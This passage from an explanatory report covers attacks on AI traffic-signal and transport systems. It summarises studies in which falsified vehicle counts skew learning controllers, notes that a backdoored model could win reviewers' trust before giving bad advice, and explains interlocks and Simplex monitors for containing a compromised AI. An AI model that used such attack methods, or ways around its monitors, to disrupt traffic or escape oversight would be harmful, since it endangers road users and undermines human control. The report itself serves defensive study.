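| Nine false vehicles added | 12 | 8 | 10 | 8 | North–south |

With the false counts, three real cars leave while eight wait another 20 seconds, a total delay of 160 vehicle-seconds. The right choice would have delayed three cars by 20 seconds each, or 60 vehicle-seconds. Six false vehicles would have been enough to change the decision. If the false queue is still there after the green, the east–west drivers may have to wait again.

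A trained network doesn't do this arithmetic explicitly, but it can fail in the same way. Because both phases are legal, the failure doesn't trigger the conflict monitor.

### Experiments with false traffic data

The best-known early demonstration targeted I-SIG, a system that plans traffic signal timings from the positions and speeds that vehicles broadcast by radio. I-SIG, which was sponsored by the US Department of Transportation and did not use a trained model, had cut total delay by 26.6% in field tests in Arizona and California. In 2018, *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, by Chen, Yin and colleagues, examined the effect of a single vehicle broadcasting false data. The vehicle was assumed to have valid digital credentials, so checking the sender's identity would not have stopped the attack. In simulation, the false data raised total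 delay by up to 68.1%, leaving traffic 23.4% worse off than without I-SIG.

The researchers then modelled a real junction, using an hour of traffic they had filmed and counted by hand. When only some vehicles had radios, the system had to estimate where the others were, and false data could distort that estimate. Under these conditions, with the system set to plan further ahead than its default, continuous attacks increased delay by 133% to 193%. In one run, queues of left-turning cars spilled into the neighbouring lanes and blocked whole approaches. About 22% of the vehicles that arrived during the jam took over seven minutes to make a half-minute trip. The signal hardware enforced minimum and maximum green times throughout, but the guaranteed minimum was too short to clear the left-turn queues.

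Learning-based controllers also depend on untampered data. In *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs*, Stern and Kiani (2026) simulated four junctions in Hennepin County, Minnesota, using the county's peak and off-peak traffic. Each junction had a separate reinforcement-learning controller, with the number of vehicles arriving and departing as its state and the reduction in total waiting time as its reward. The simulated attack added false vehicles to the counts for a randomly chosen phase, at five levels of severity. They ran each level ten times over 45 simulated minutes and counted stopped vehicles.

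With untampered data, the learning controllers generally left fewer vehicles stopped than a fixed timing plan did, although at peak times demand was too high for either to keep queues stable. The learning controllers did worse as the attack grew more severe, while the fixed plan was unaffected. Stern and Kiani present the results as graphs without percentages, so the size of the loss is hard to compare with other studies. An attacker who chose targets deliberately could probably do more damage than their random attack did.

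Fixed-time traffic signals don't use live traffic counts, so an attacker can't disrupt them by falsifying those counts. However, engineers calculate fixed plans from earlier traffic measurements, and Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016) showed in *Vulnerability of Fixed-Time Control of Signalized Intersections to Cyber-Tampering* that an attacker who falsifies those measurements can make queues build up. Someone with access to the signal cabinet can also change the plan directly. Stern's description of fixed-time signals as "bulletproof when it comes to cybersecurity", in CCAT's *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals*, is therefore too strong as a general claim.

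Saleh and colleagues measured the effect of a similar attack at a simulated junction in Cologne. With untampered data, vehicles waited 5.3 seconds on average under the learning controller. The average rose to 15.4 seconds when up to ten false vehicles were reported in each of two lanes on one approach, and to 27.2 seconds with up to twenty. Both averages were still below the 38.9 seconds under a fixed-time plan, the older technology. Only an unrealistic attacker, able to alter every reading in any direction, pushed the average above the fixed-time plan's, to about 56 seconds.

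The average obscures how unevenly the attack affected the different approaches. With up to ten false vehicles per lane, the wait on the attacker's own approach fell slightly, from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while on the other three it rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. The attacked approach's share of green time rose from 46% to 66%. Keeping the controller's design secret would not have helped much, because an attacker who knew nothing about the controller did about as much damage as one with full access to its internals. Saleh and colleagues repeated the test on five separately trained controllers and all of them performed worse, so the weakness wasn't limited to one model.

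Under attack, I-SIG did worse than the signals it replaced, while the Cologne controller still did better than a fixed plan. Whether a compromised controller does worse than its fallback depends on how good the fallback is, so a city would have to measure its own fallback's performance before deciding when to switch to it. CERIAS (2026), Purdue University's security research centre, reports another result in this range, a 62.5% rise in average delay when a fake connected vehicle sent false detections to a learning-based system.

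### Repairing the data before the controller uses it

One defence is to check vehicle reports against data from equipment the attacker doesn't control. Chen and colleagues suggested using the detectors already buried at stop lines. *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, by Shen, Wan and colleagues, describes later work on this idea by some of the same researchers and others. Stern suggests comparing counts between neighbouring junctions, because cars that leave one should turn up at the next, but his simulation did not test this.

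Li and colleagues tried to repair the data instead. When sensors failed, their reconstruction model performed about 13% better on average than RobustLight, an earlier defence, so its benefit over having no defence is larger. In one simulation of 12 junctions in Jinan, China, an attack tailored to a learning controller raised the average journey time to 521 seconds, compared with 428 under a fixed plan. RobustLight cut the journey time under attack to 388 seconds, and the newer model cut it to 286.

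The repair was much less reliable when sensors were missing. With half of them disabled in the same Jinan network, journeys under another learning controller averaged 1,046 seconds. The repair reduced that to 867 seconds, still twice as long as under the fixed plan. In one Hangzhou test, however, journeys took 395 seconds with the repaired controller and 496 under the fixed plan. An operator who has lost half the sensors might still do better to switch to stored timings than to rely on reconstructed readings. In a few tests with random noise, the repair made journeys slightly longer than leaving the corrupted readings alone.

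Li and colleagues applied the repair directly to corrupted readings, so their results don't include the effects of missed attacks or false alarms. They also ran the attacks only in simulation, not during the nine-hour hardware run.

### What the delay figures leave out

These experiments mostly measure delay or stopped vehicles in simulation, and none measures crashes. Stern and Kiani suggest that frustrated drivers may have more accidents, which is plausible, but their simulation didn't model it. Pedestrians who give up waiting and cross on red are missing too.

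Delay can itself be dangerous if it holds up an ambulance. Li and colleagues recorded waits for emergency vehicles in one simulation based on Cologne. Under one controller, random noise in the data increased the wait from 8 seconds to 25, but under another the wait fell from 6 seconds to zero. Neither figure is much use, because a wait that falls when the data gets worse probably reflects a tiny number of emergency vehicles.

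The signal-control experiments also mostly test false inputs, so a defence that does well in them could still fail against an altered model or a replaced command. Wang and colleagues recommend prioritising defences by multiplying each attack's likelihood by its effect on the wider transport system, but they knew of only one study that had assessed the risk of data attacks on transport this way.

### Is a person's approval enough?

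Many transport AIs only advise, and their operators rely on staff to reject bad advice, as the FAA does with SMART. This is still the norm in air traffic control. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) states that no system anywhere automates controllers' decision-making. Staff approval is a sufficient check only if nobody can bypass it to let the AI act by itself, and if trained staff recognise dangerous or foolish recommendations. The evidence that they do is mixed.

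The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Participants who viewed AI favourably also made fewer corrections.

The most relevant experiment for transport, in *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), had pilots choose where to divert. In one scenario, the AI recommended Hanover without accounting for heavy traffic there, and pilots who asked about traffic learned that the airport was running out of capacity. One pilot in eight chose Hanover without considering the traffic when using a baseline system without the AI, compared with six, four and three in eight using three versions of the AI. The groups were tiny, and by a standard one-sided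 test only the difference between one and six is unlikely to be due to chance. Still, an attacker would want to give this kind of advice, which seemed sensible from the information displayed but was wrong because traffic was missing from it.

Experience helps people catch bad AI advice, but perhaps not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the rates were 79.7% and 19.8%. The system was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these rates don't carry over directly to a hospital,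 let alone a control room. The order of good and bad suggestions is more relevant here, because a backdoored model would also give good advice for a long time before it gave bad advice.

Other studies are more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with people at the US Military Academy and found low rates of switching to wrong AI advice, 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them harder to sway. The experiment did not test whether people overlook problems that an AI fails to mention. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, where experts did tasks that matched their real work. Many of the studies that found a strong effect used online workers with little reason to be careful.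 In a trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists caught most of a language model's fabrications and made fewer errors overall with the model than without it.

People who know their job and have time to do it can catch many ordinary AI errors, but they may not catch an attack. Ordinary errors aren't designed to get past the reviewer, whereas an attacker can choose a plausible recommendation and a busy moment. Asking the AI to explain itself isn't a dependable remedy either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. If the inputs are false, even an accurate explanation of the AI's reasoning will cite the false data.

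The value of a reviewer's approval also depends on what the attacker has changed. If the inputs are false, the reviewer needs a separate source of information, such as a phone call to the station or a camera on another network. If the model has been altered, the reviewer needs enough skill and time to work out an answer without it on the rare occasion when this matters. If the attacker replaces the outputs, approval may achieve nothing. For example, a traffic engineer can correctly approve a 30-second green light and an attacker can change it to 50 seconds on the way to the signal cabinet, so someone has to check what the lights actually do to detect the change.

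A city or railway doesn't know how well its human reviewers catch bad recommendations until it tests them. It could do this as Dratsch and colleagues did with radiologists, by mixing known bad recommendations into a realistic simulator session and counting how many the reviewers approve.

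## What attackers have done to transport systems so far

Simulated attacks show what false data could do to traffic signals, but not how likely anyone is to try such an attack. A deliberate attack requires capability, intent and access to the target. A skilled criminal who only wants money may never try to disrupt a signal, and an angry passenger with neither the skills nor a password would be unable to. AI can increase attackers' capability by giving them better tools, and their access by adding entry points.

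As of early December 2026, there is no public case of an attacker harming people by compromising a transport AI. Attackers have mostly stolen data, demanded ransoms and interrupted ticket sales.

### Four depths of intrusion

One way to compare incidents is by how close the attacker came to the equipment that moves or stops vehicles.

| Depth | What the attacker reaches | Usual effect | AI that might be there |
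|---|---|---|---|
| Business systems | Email, staff accounts, customer records | Stolen data, staff locked out | Planning models, stored training data |
| Passenger services | Ticketing, check-in, travel information | Queues and lost sales | Customer-service chatbots |
| Operational networks | Computers that monitor traffic or supply data to the people controlling it | Missing or false information, and perhaps a route to equipment | Forecasting and dispatching aids |
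| Physical control | Signals, points, brakes, or the commands sent to them | Vehicles stop, or move when they shouldn't | Models that choose green times |

An attack can cause a lot of disruption without reaching the systems that control traffic. In September 2025, ransomware (software that locks files so that criminals can demand payment) disabled check-in software that Collins Aerospace supplied to several European airports. Air traffic control worked normally, but staff at Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin checked passengers in by hand for days, and airlines cancelled flights.

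### Stolen data and missing tickets

The 2024 attack on Transport for London (TfL) mainly affected business systems and some online services, while trains and buses kept running. All 28,000 employees had to visit a TfL office to reset their passwords, according to ITPro's *‘Hacking groups have the transport network firmly in their sights’* (2026). Two members of the hacking group Scattered Spider had pleaded guilty by late June 2026. ITPro puts the cost of the attack at £29 million, while ThreatCluster's *Network Rail Faces Over 7 Million Cyber Attacks in Three Months* (2026) puts it at £39 million.

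Two Tokyo railway companies disclosed attacks over one weekend in September 2026, and *Japanese Railway Operators Hit with Weekend Cyber Attacks* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes their statements. Tokyo Metro announced on 27 September that an intruder had obtained the email addresses of 59,000 members of its loyalty scheme. Ransomware struck Keio on 26 September, and the company disconnected systems from the internet. The attack disrupted sales systems at some Keio group companies, and Keio's hotel warned of slow replies to enquiries, but Keio reported "no impact on railway operations".

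A security incident at INIT Cloud Solutions in Germany affected passengers more directly. The company runs the ticketing platform behind many local transport apps, including one for the Deutschlandticket, a nationwide subscription for local and regional transport. On 25 November 2026 it found what it called "irregularities" in its systems and isolated them, and the apps were disrupted from the next day, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *German public transportation apps disrupted for week after suspected cyberattack*. Passengers in Berlin, Dresden, Mainz and elsewhere had trouble buying or displaying tickets. In Bielefeld the incident also affected some ticket counters and the city's bike hire. The operator in Dormagen asked inspectors to be lenient and offered to help passengers reverse €60 fines.

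INIT confirmed a security incident on 1 December but did not disclose its nature. Passengers had a temporary solution by 5 December, according to WinFuture's *HandyTicket Deutschland* (2026). Bahnblogstelle's *Wenn das Deutschlandticket nicht angezeigt wird* (2026) reported that the outage was still causing passengers problems on 6 December, ten days after it began. INIT's parent company put the damage at a six-figure sum, according to *init meldet Störung bei Cloud-Tochter* (2026).

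Other companies recovered much faster. Attackers flooded Deutsche Bahn's website and app with traffic, in waves starting at midday on a Tuesday. The systems were largely stable by the next morning, according to Searchlight Cyber. South African Airways lost its website, app and several internal systems one Saturday in May 2025 and restored them the same day, according to The Record's *South African Airways says cyberattack disrupted operational systems*.

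A flood of network traffic leaves nothing behind once it stops, but after an intrusion the operator has to find out what the intruder changed before reconnecting anything. INIT refused to fully restore its platform until it could run it securely. If the affected systems included a trained model, the operator would also have to check it for backdoors, which could take a long time.

INIT's customers lost their ticketing even though the intrusion was at their supplier. ITPro describes two similar cases in Britain. In 2024 someone made the Wi-Fi at railway stations display messages about terrorist attacks. They probably got in through Telent, the contractor that ran the Wi-Fi for Network Rail, which owns most of Britain's rail infrastructure. More recently, an intruder obtained files about the train operator LNER from one of its suppliers. Breaking into one supplier can affect many sites, as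 with the vendor's account at the invented junction.

### Malware on an air traffic network

South Africa's air traffic authority, Air Traffic and Navigation Services (ATNS), found malware on an operational network that supports weather services for air traffic control. It disclosed this in a tender for forensic investigators, issued on 18 September 2026 and summarised in *Дата проникновения — неизвестна. Группировка — неизвестна. Адреса — в Китае* (Antipov, 2026). A preliminary analysis linked the malware to the early stages of ransomware attacks. Monitoring tools also detected possible data transfers to internet addresses in China, but this isn't enough to identify the attacker. ATNS said it had contained the incident and removed the malware, but it has not disclosed when the intrusion began. There is no public evidence that the incident cancelled flights or endangered aircraft.

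The headline of Park (2026), *Ransomware Hits South Africa Air Traffic Control*, overstates the evidence, because nobody has reported that the attackers locked any files. Park also infers from the request for outside help that ATNS had failed to contain the intrusion. But an organisation may well hire investigators after removing malware to learn how it got in and what it did, which is what ATNS wanted them to find out.

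Planning tools such as the FAA's SMART rely on weather data, which an attacker might be able to falsify without entering an air traffic network. The Record's *South Africa’s government-run weather service knocked offline by cyberattack* describes an attack that limited access to a service airlines use. Forecasters noticed the outage and posted daily updates on social media instead, but they might have taken much longer to notice small changes to the data. An attacker who breaches only a data supplier can thus influence traffic if an AI component uses the altered data.

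It is less clear how far attackers got into the systems of Transnet, South Africa's state-owned ports operator. A cyberattack on the weekend of 5–6 December 2026 stopped five container terminals in Durban, according to ABC News' *South Africa's ports operator races to restore container terminal operations after cyberattack* (2026). Transnet declared force majeure, a legal notice that it couldn't meet its contracts, according to Monitum OT's *Cyberattack halts five container terminals at South African port operator Transnet* (2026). Transnet expected all five to be fully working by the end of Monday 7 December, according to TechCentral's *Transnet expects quick recovery from malware incident* (2026). A terminal can stop because its cranes don't work or because staff can't look up where each container should go, and it is unclear from the first reports which happened here. During an attack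 on Transnet in 2021, staff reportedly recorded ship movements by hand, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Cyber attacks expose the vulnerability of South Africa's ports*.

### Attacks that moved equipment

Attackers have occasionally taken physical control of equipment. In 2008 a teenager in Łódź, Poland, switched tram points with a home-made remote control, derailing four trams and injuring a dozen people. Others have stopped Polish trains by radio. Outside transport, attackers took remote control of a dam in western Norway in April 2025 and opened a valve for four hours (Redelinghuys, 2026, *SA’s critical infrastructure is running on unpatched systems. Attackers know that*). Malware called Triton also reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant.

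None of these attackers compromised an AI component. The Łódź case is still a warning for anyone connecting AI to field equipment, because even an unsophisticated attacker can hurt people if the equipment accepts commands from anyone.

### Network Rail's 7.1 million attacks

Network Rail blocked 7,129,314 malicious emails between December 2025 and March 2026, according to figures released under freedom of information law. News reports described them as cyberattacks. The shares below are calculated from ITPro's breakdown.

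| Type of email | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked at the network's edge | 4,730,158 | 66.3% |
| Spam | 2,066,392 | 29.0% |
| Phishing (messages that try to trick staff) | 331,352 | 4.6% |
| Carrying malware | 1,412 | 0.02% |

Mail systems typically block email at the edge because of who sent it or how it is addressed, before examining its contents. Most of the other blocked emails were spam, and only about one blocked email in 5,000 was classed as carrying malware. ITPro also reports an average of more than 800,000 attacks a day, which can't be right, because 7.1 million emails over four months is about 59,000 a day.

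Even a correct total of blocked emails would be a poor measure of danger. It goes up when Network Rail tightens its filter or when spammers who aren't targeting railways send more email. It leaves out every harmful email that got through, as well as attacks that don't use email, such as logging in with a stolen password.

Percentage increases can also mislead when the number of attacks is small. Cyberattacks on aviation rose 600% in a year, according to ATC News' *Cybersecurity central to industry’s digital transformation* (2026), which takes the figure from Thales, a company that sells security products. Antipov explains that Thales was counting ransomware attacks and found 27 major ones in the 16 months to April 2025. That is fewer than two a month, so a few extra cases could produce a large percentage increase.

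Attack counts also exclude disruption from other causes. A technical fault in Britain's air traffic control service affected more than 330,000 passengers over two days in September 2026, and the service ruled out a cyberattack, according to eNCA's *Cyberattack ruled out in UK air traffic glitch* (2026). Estimating the cost of one successful attack is more useful for planning. In a report released by the British government and cited by ITPro, the consultancy KPMG estimated that a major attack on the rail network could cost £1.8 billion for a week of disruption, including up to £1.4 billion in lost economic output.

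### Attackers who use AI

On 1 December 2026 Microsoft published an account of a series of intrusions where the attackers appeared to have help from AI. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) describes how this help sped up attacks on servers that run Linux, a widely used operating system. At one internet provider, the attackers compromised three more servers within 13 minutes. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Microsoft* (2026), they used CyberStrikeAI, a tool built for authorised security testing.

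Microsoft suspects that attackers used similar tools in seven other intrusions, including one at a national rail provider, but could not definitively link them to a single attacker, according to Industrial Cyber Brief's *Microsoft links AI-driven attacks to ISP and rail provider intrusions* (2026). Industrial Cyber Brief places the affected systems at Purdue Levels 4 and 5, the business levels of the hierarchy, so the case isn't evidence that AI-assisted attackers have reached railway signals. Microsoft found no evidence that the attack on the internet provider was fully autonomous.

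The techniques were familiar, but an attacker who needs 13 minutes can finish before anyone looks if an operator's staff review security alerts each morning. In its annual report on the year to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) concluded that AI had shortened the security cycle from days to minutes. Only that spring, it had said that attackers' more autonomous uses of AI had not yet been observed at scale. Microsoft sells security products and has an interest in stressing the danger, but it isn't the only company to report such attacks. According to CyberInsider, Cisco researchers found a criminal group using AI-assisted tools against web servers, with a target list of roughly 170,000 web addresses.

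That group wanted to steal data and manipulate search results. Criminals who work through such a long list may break into a railway's server without meaning to attack a railway. They may then hold the company to ransom or sell their access to someone with other aims. This makes intent hard to judge from the first intrusion. Adams (2026), in *SA’s ransomware problem is hiding a much bigger question*, writes that the incidents at ATNS and other South African victims mostly look like crime, but that it isn't clear the country would recognise one that was something else.

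AI may also reduce the expertise an attacker needs to interfere with industrial equipment. Security researchers at Vedere Labs used the AI model Claude to adapt an attack on one model of industrial controller to work on others, according to 0dayNews, which also published Park's article. This was research, not a real attack, but operators have long benefited from how few criminals understand their equipment.

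### Is the risk low, or is the record too short?

Attackers are not known to have caused harm through transport AI, which could mean that the risk is low. Criminals have been breaking into transport companies for years, usually for money, which they can get by locking office computers or selling customer data. Disrupting a junction earns them nothing and attracts the police. Even the intruder on the ATNS network is not known to have tried to affect flights.

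That is good evidence about criminals but much weaker evidence about governments, whose hackers may enter a network and wait for a conflict. Microsoft lists this advance positioning among its main concerns for critical infrastructure in 2026, along with a shift from stealing data to disrupting operations. In September 2024, hackers attacked the company that runs German air traffic control. The country's information security agency attributed the attack to APT28, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, according to INCIBE's *Cyberattack on German air traffic control* (2024). The company said air traffic was unaffected but published no details. If no disruption follows such an intrusion, the hackers could have left or could still be waiting.

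Another explanation is that AI in transport control is too new, and reporting too incomplete, for the record to reveal much. The FAA announced SMART's national expansion only in November 2026. Some simple arithmetic shows how little a short clean record proves. Suppose successful attacks on a type of AI system occur at random, at an average rate of *λ* per system per year, and that a fraction *p* of them becomes public. The chance of seeing no public case in *n* system-years is $e^{-\lambda pn}$. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record is

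$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{pn} \approx \frac{3}{pn}$$

Ten systems that each ran for a year with no publicly known attack could still each face up to 0.3 attacks a year, or roughly one every three years, assuming every attack becomes public. If only half do, the limit doubles to 0.6. With a thousand system-years and no known attacks, the limit would be 0.003 if every attack becomes public and 0.006 if half do. But attackers don't strike at random, and a single flaw in a widely used product could expose every system at once, so even a long record without known attacks is less reassuring than these figures suggest.

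Reporting is certainly incomplete. The details of the ATNS intrusion came out because the authority needed to hire investigators. A week after its apps failed, INIT still had not disclosed what kind of incident it had suffered. Reporting duties vary between countries, and operators can't report attacks they have mistaken for faults.

But secrecy can't explain everything, because that argument could justify any level of alarm. Investigators would examine a fatal train or air crash closely, so undiscovered attacks are more likely to have caused delays or near misses than deaths. The low-risk explanation is therefore probably right about deaths so far, but a poor basis for a forecast because attackers are gaining capability and access. An operator that can't estimate how often attacks will succeed can still work out the most dangerous command its AI could send and check what would block it.

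## What a safety interlock is, and what makes it independent

A command from a compromised AI can do harm only if the equipment carries it out. In a microwave oven, switches cut the power when someone opens the door, whatever the control chip is doing. Those switches are a safety interlock, and they would work just as well if someone had tampered with the chip. Interlocks therefore matter for AI security, even though engineers designed most of them for faults and human error.

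Safety standards use a broader term, the safety function. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' republication of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, defines it as a function meant to achieve or maintain a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event". An interlock is a safety function that blocks a dangerous command or state. Each interlock protects only against particular events. For example, the oven's door switches keep microwaves in, but they won't prevent the food from catching fire.

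TR 5469 also gives the usual order of preference for reducing risk: make the design inherently safe, then add protective devices, then warn users. Interlocks are protective devices, so if an operator can avoid giving an AI the power to send a dangerous command, that is better than using an interlock to block the command.

### Alarms, firewalls and stop buttons

An alarm warns a person but doesn't block anything. Safety engineers in the process industries have long disagreed about whether an alarm that prompts an operator to press a button counts as a safety instrumented function, their term for an instrumented protection with a reliability target. Ed Marszal, who heads a safety consultancy, argues in Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* that it doesn't, because nothing in the loop acts automatically. His stricter view is right for a compromised AI, because trained staff miss some bad recommendations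 and an attacker may have altered the screen in front of them.

An interlock checks what a command would do to the equipment. A firewall decides which messages may enter a network, mostly by who sent them and what type they are. It can keep unauthorized senders from reaching a signal controller, but it will pass a dangerous command from a permitted sender, and a compromised AI is usually a permitted sender.

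Developers often write a limit into the AI's own software, such as a line of code that reduces any requested speed above 30 km/h to 30. This catches the model's mistakes, but an attacker who can alter the software can delete the line.

An emergency stop button acts directly on the equipment, often through wires that no software can override. But it does nothing until a person notices the danger and presses it.

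### From mechanical parts to shared computers

Interlocks differ in how hard they are to tamper with. The table runs from the hardest to the easiest to alter remotely.

| Grade | How it blocks | What an attacker would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | A physical part is in the way. On some high-voltage cabinets, the switch traps the door key until someone turns the power off | Reach the device with tools or a copied key |
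| Relay | Electrically operated switches, wired so that one circuit can't close while another is live | Reach the wiring |
| Separate computer | A program on its own processor checks each command | Get into that processor, perhaps through its maintenance port or software updates |
| Same computer | A protected program runs beside the AI | Break out of the AI's part of the computer, or crash the system that both programs need |

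Designers of nuclear weapons chose mechanical safeguards, without software, to prevent accidental detonation. Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* credits their success to simple mechanical systems and the principles of isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. Roughly, isolation means that barriers keep stray energy away from the detonators, incompatibility means that the arming signal is unlike anything an accident would produce, and inoperability means that a part the weapon needs fails early in a fire or crash. Aircraft carrying nuclear weapons crashed at Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland in the 1960s, and neither crash set off a nuclear explosion.

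For the separate-computer grade, *S3A* (2012) describes a design that puts the protective functions on a dedicated chip, away from the processor that runs the complex controller. Its monitor tracks the computer's behaviour as well as the physical equipment, so it may detect an intrusion before the equipment behaves abnormally.

On a shared computer, an accidental fault can remove the protection. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that if a fault in the operating system crashes the safety program, the equipment is no longer safe. An attacker who gained control of the operating system could crash the safety program deliberately.

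Interlocks in the higher grades are limited to simpler conditions. A relay can detect that a gate is open, but it can't calculate whether an approaching vehicle still has room to stop. Checking more complicated conditions takes more computing and more sensors, which give an attacker more to alter.

An interlock in a separate box is not necessarily independent, because it can still share weaknesses with the AI. If it gets its measurements from the AI's sensors, false data can cause both to respond wrongly. Someone who steals a contractor's password can compromise both systems if the password works on each. An attack on a shared power supply, network or software library can also affect the two together. To assess independence, an engineer has to trace everything the interlock needs to work and check which of those things an intruder in the AI could reach.

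### When an interlock contains a compromised AI

Suppose an AI drives a passenger shuttle along a private road at an airport, and a separate device applies the brakes before the shuttle can hit the barrier at the end. The reasons for expecting this device to contain a compromised AI form an argument with four premises:

1. Coverage: the harm can happen only through a command or state that the interlock covers.
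2. Recognition: the interlock can recognise that command or state from trustworthy inputs.
3. Tamper resistance: the attacker cannot alter the interlock.
4. Time: the equipment can reach a safe state before the harm occurs.
5. Therefore, the compromised AI cannot cause that harm.

If the four premises are true, the conclusion follows. The argument applies to one harm at a time, so an operator has to repeat it for each. The shuttle's brake device guards against a collision with the barrier, but it would not stop the AI from closing the doors on a passenger. If a premise is false, the interlock no longer rules out the harm, though the harm may still never happen.

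Interlocks most often miss harm that comes from a series of commands that are each acceptable. For example, a traffic signal can legally give an empty road one long green after another, but together these can delay an ambulance. The gap is more basic in air traffic control, where no interlock covers a controller's instructions to pilots.

To recognize the danger, the shuttle's device needs its own measurement of the distance to the barrier, because an attacker could move the barrier on the AI's map. How well the interlock resists tampering depends on its grade and on who can change its settings. Even a well-isolated device may have an off switch for maintenance, which an attacker could use. Whether the device can act in time depends on physics and on whether there is a safe state to reach. A shuttle can reach one by stopping on the road, an option an aircraft in flight doesn't have.

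The argument leaves out ordinary breakdowns. A device that nobody can tamper with may still have a burnt-out relay when it is needed. For real equipment, "cannot" has to mean "cannot unless the interlock is broken", and engineers can measure how likely that is.

### Runtime assurance and Simplex

The oven's switches only have to detect whether the door is open, but an interlock for a moving vehicle must also determine whether a command that is harmless now would make a crash unavoidable later. Runtime assurance addresses this problem by letting a simple, trusted monitor override a complex, untrusted controller. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

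Sha's later summary, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. The program has a slow sorting method that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that is too complex to verify. The computer runs the fast method first, allowing it to rearrange the items but not to add, remove or change any. A short check then confirms that the list is in order. If the check fails or the fast method takes too long, the slow method sorts the list instead. The output is provably correct however bad the fast method is, and would be even if a person did the fast sorting.

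Vehicles are harder because nobody can check a finished journey before it happens. Simplex instead checks whether each command leaves a way back to safety. On the shuttle, it would work like this:

1. The untrusted controller, here the AI, proposes a command such as "accelerate".
2. The monitor predicts where the shuttle would be, and how fast it would be moving, after obeying.
3. The switching rule compares that prediction with what the brakes can do. If they could still stop the shuttle short of the barrier, the command goes through.
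4. If they could not, the monitor rejects the command and a simple backup controller applies the brakes.

Sha would have the monitor reject any command that might lead to instability and accept every other command, without needing to establish whether it is wise or even correct. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that the switching rule is the part engineers have to design for each system.

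The Boeing 777 uses a related arrangement. Its normal flight controller runs sophisticated software specific to the aircraft, while its secondary controller uses rules that were developed for the 747 and had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

Runtime assurance works without any knowledge of the main controller's internals, which is its most useful property for security. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the untrusted controller was a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above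 the ground. The system didn't need to know why the pilot had failed to recover, because it only had to predict that the aircraft would hit the ground.

This kind of monitor can treat an AI that an attacker has altered as another faulty controller. But an attacker, unlike an unconscious pilot, might also interfere with the altimeter. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the mathematical guarantee becomes invalid when the real vehicle differs significantly from the model of it, as the shuttle would on an icy road if the model assumed a dry one. They see runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence in safety, not as a reason to install a main controller that nobody trusts at all.

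Sha lists three conditions for the simple part to work. Faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt it, it must run on time, and it must keep working despite the faults its designers planned for. The first two are close to the premises of tamper resistance and time, while the third covers the breakdowns that the containment argument leaves out. His conditions do not mention recognition, which was a problem in a laboratory at his own university, where cars collided because the camera system sometimes misjudged their positions. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, used Simplex to rebuild the camera system so that it also reported the uncertainty of each position, and the cars stopped when their positions were uncertain. In trials, the new system reported cars correctly at least 99% of the time, which is good for a laboratory, but an attacker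 would look for the cases where it fails.

### Why the switch must come early

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish allowed states from safe ones using the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is allowed because it is not touching the wall, but it is not safe because the car can no longer avoid the wall. Stopping in two feet would take a deceleration of about 167 times gravity. A monitor that acted only when the car entered a forbidden state would therefore be too late to prevent the crash.

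The switching rule has to use the boundary of what *Certified Control* (2021) calls the recovery region, the set of states from which the trusted controller can always regain control. For a vehicle that brakes at a constant rate *a* and has a distance *d* left, the highest safe speed is

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{2ad}$$

If the shuttle is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 10² ÷ (2 × 2) = 25 metres to stop. But the monitor checks at intervals, and the brakes take time to engage. If these delays total one second, the shuttle travels another 10 metres before it starts to slow, so its stopping distance is 35 metres.

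Even 35 metres is too short if the AI is hostile, because it can accelerate during that second. At 1 metre per second squared, the shuttle would cover 10.5 metres and reach 11 metres per second before the brakes engaged, and would then need another 30.25 metres to stop. The switch therefore has to be about 41 metres from the barrier. If it were at 25 metres, the shuttle would hit the barrier at nearly 8 metres per second, or about 29 km/h, with its brakes fully on.

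An even earlier switch would allow for wet roads and worn brakes, but it would also interrupt more journeys that were never in danger. Staff who get tired of needless stops may look for ways to turn the protection off. Designers therefore try to make the interlock intervene as little as safety allows.

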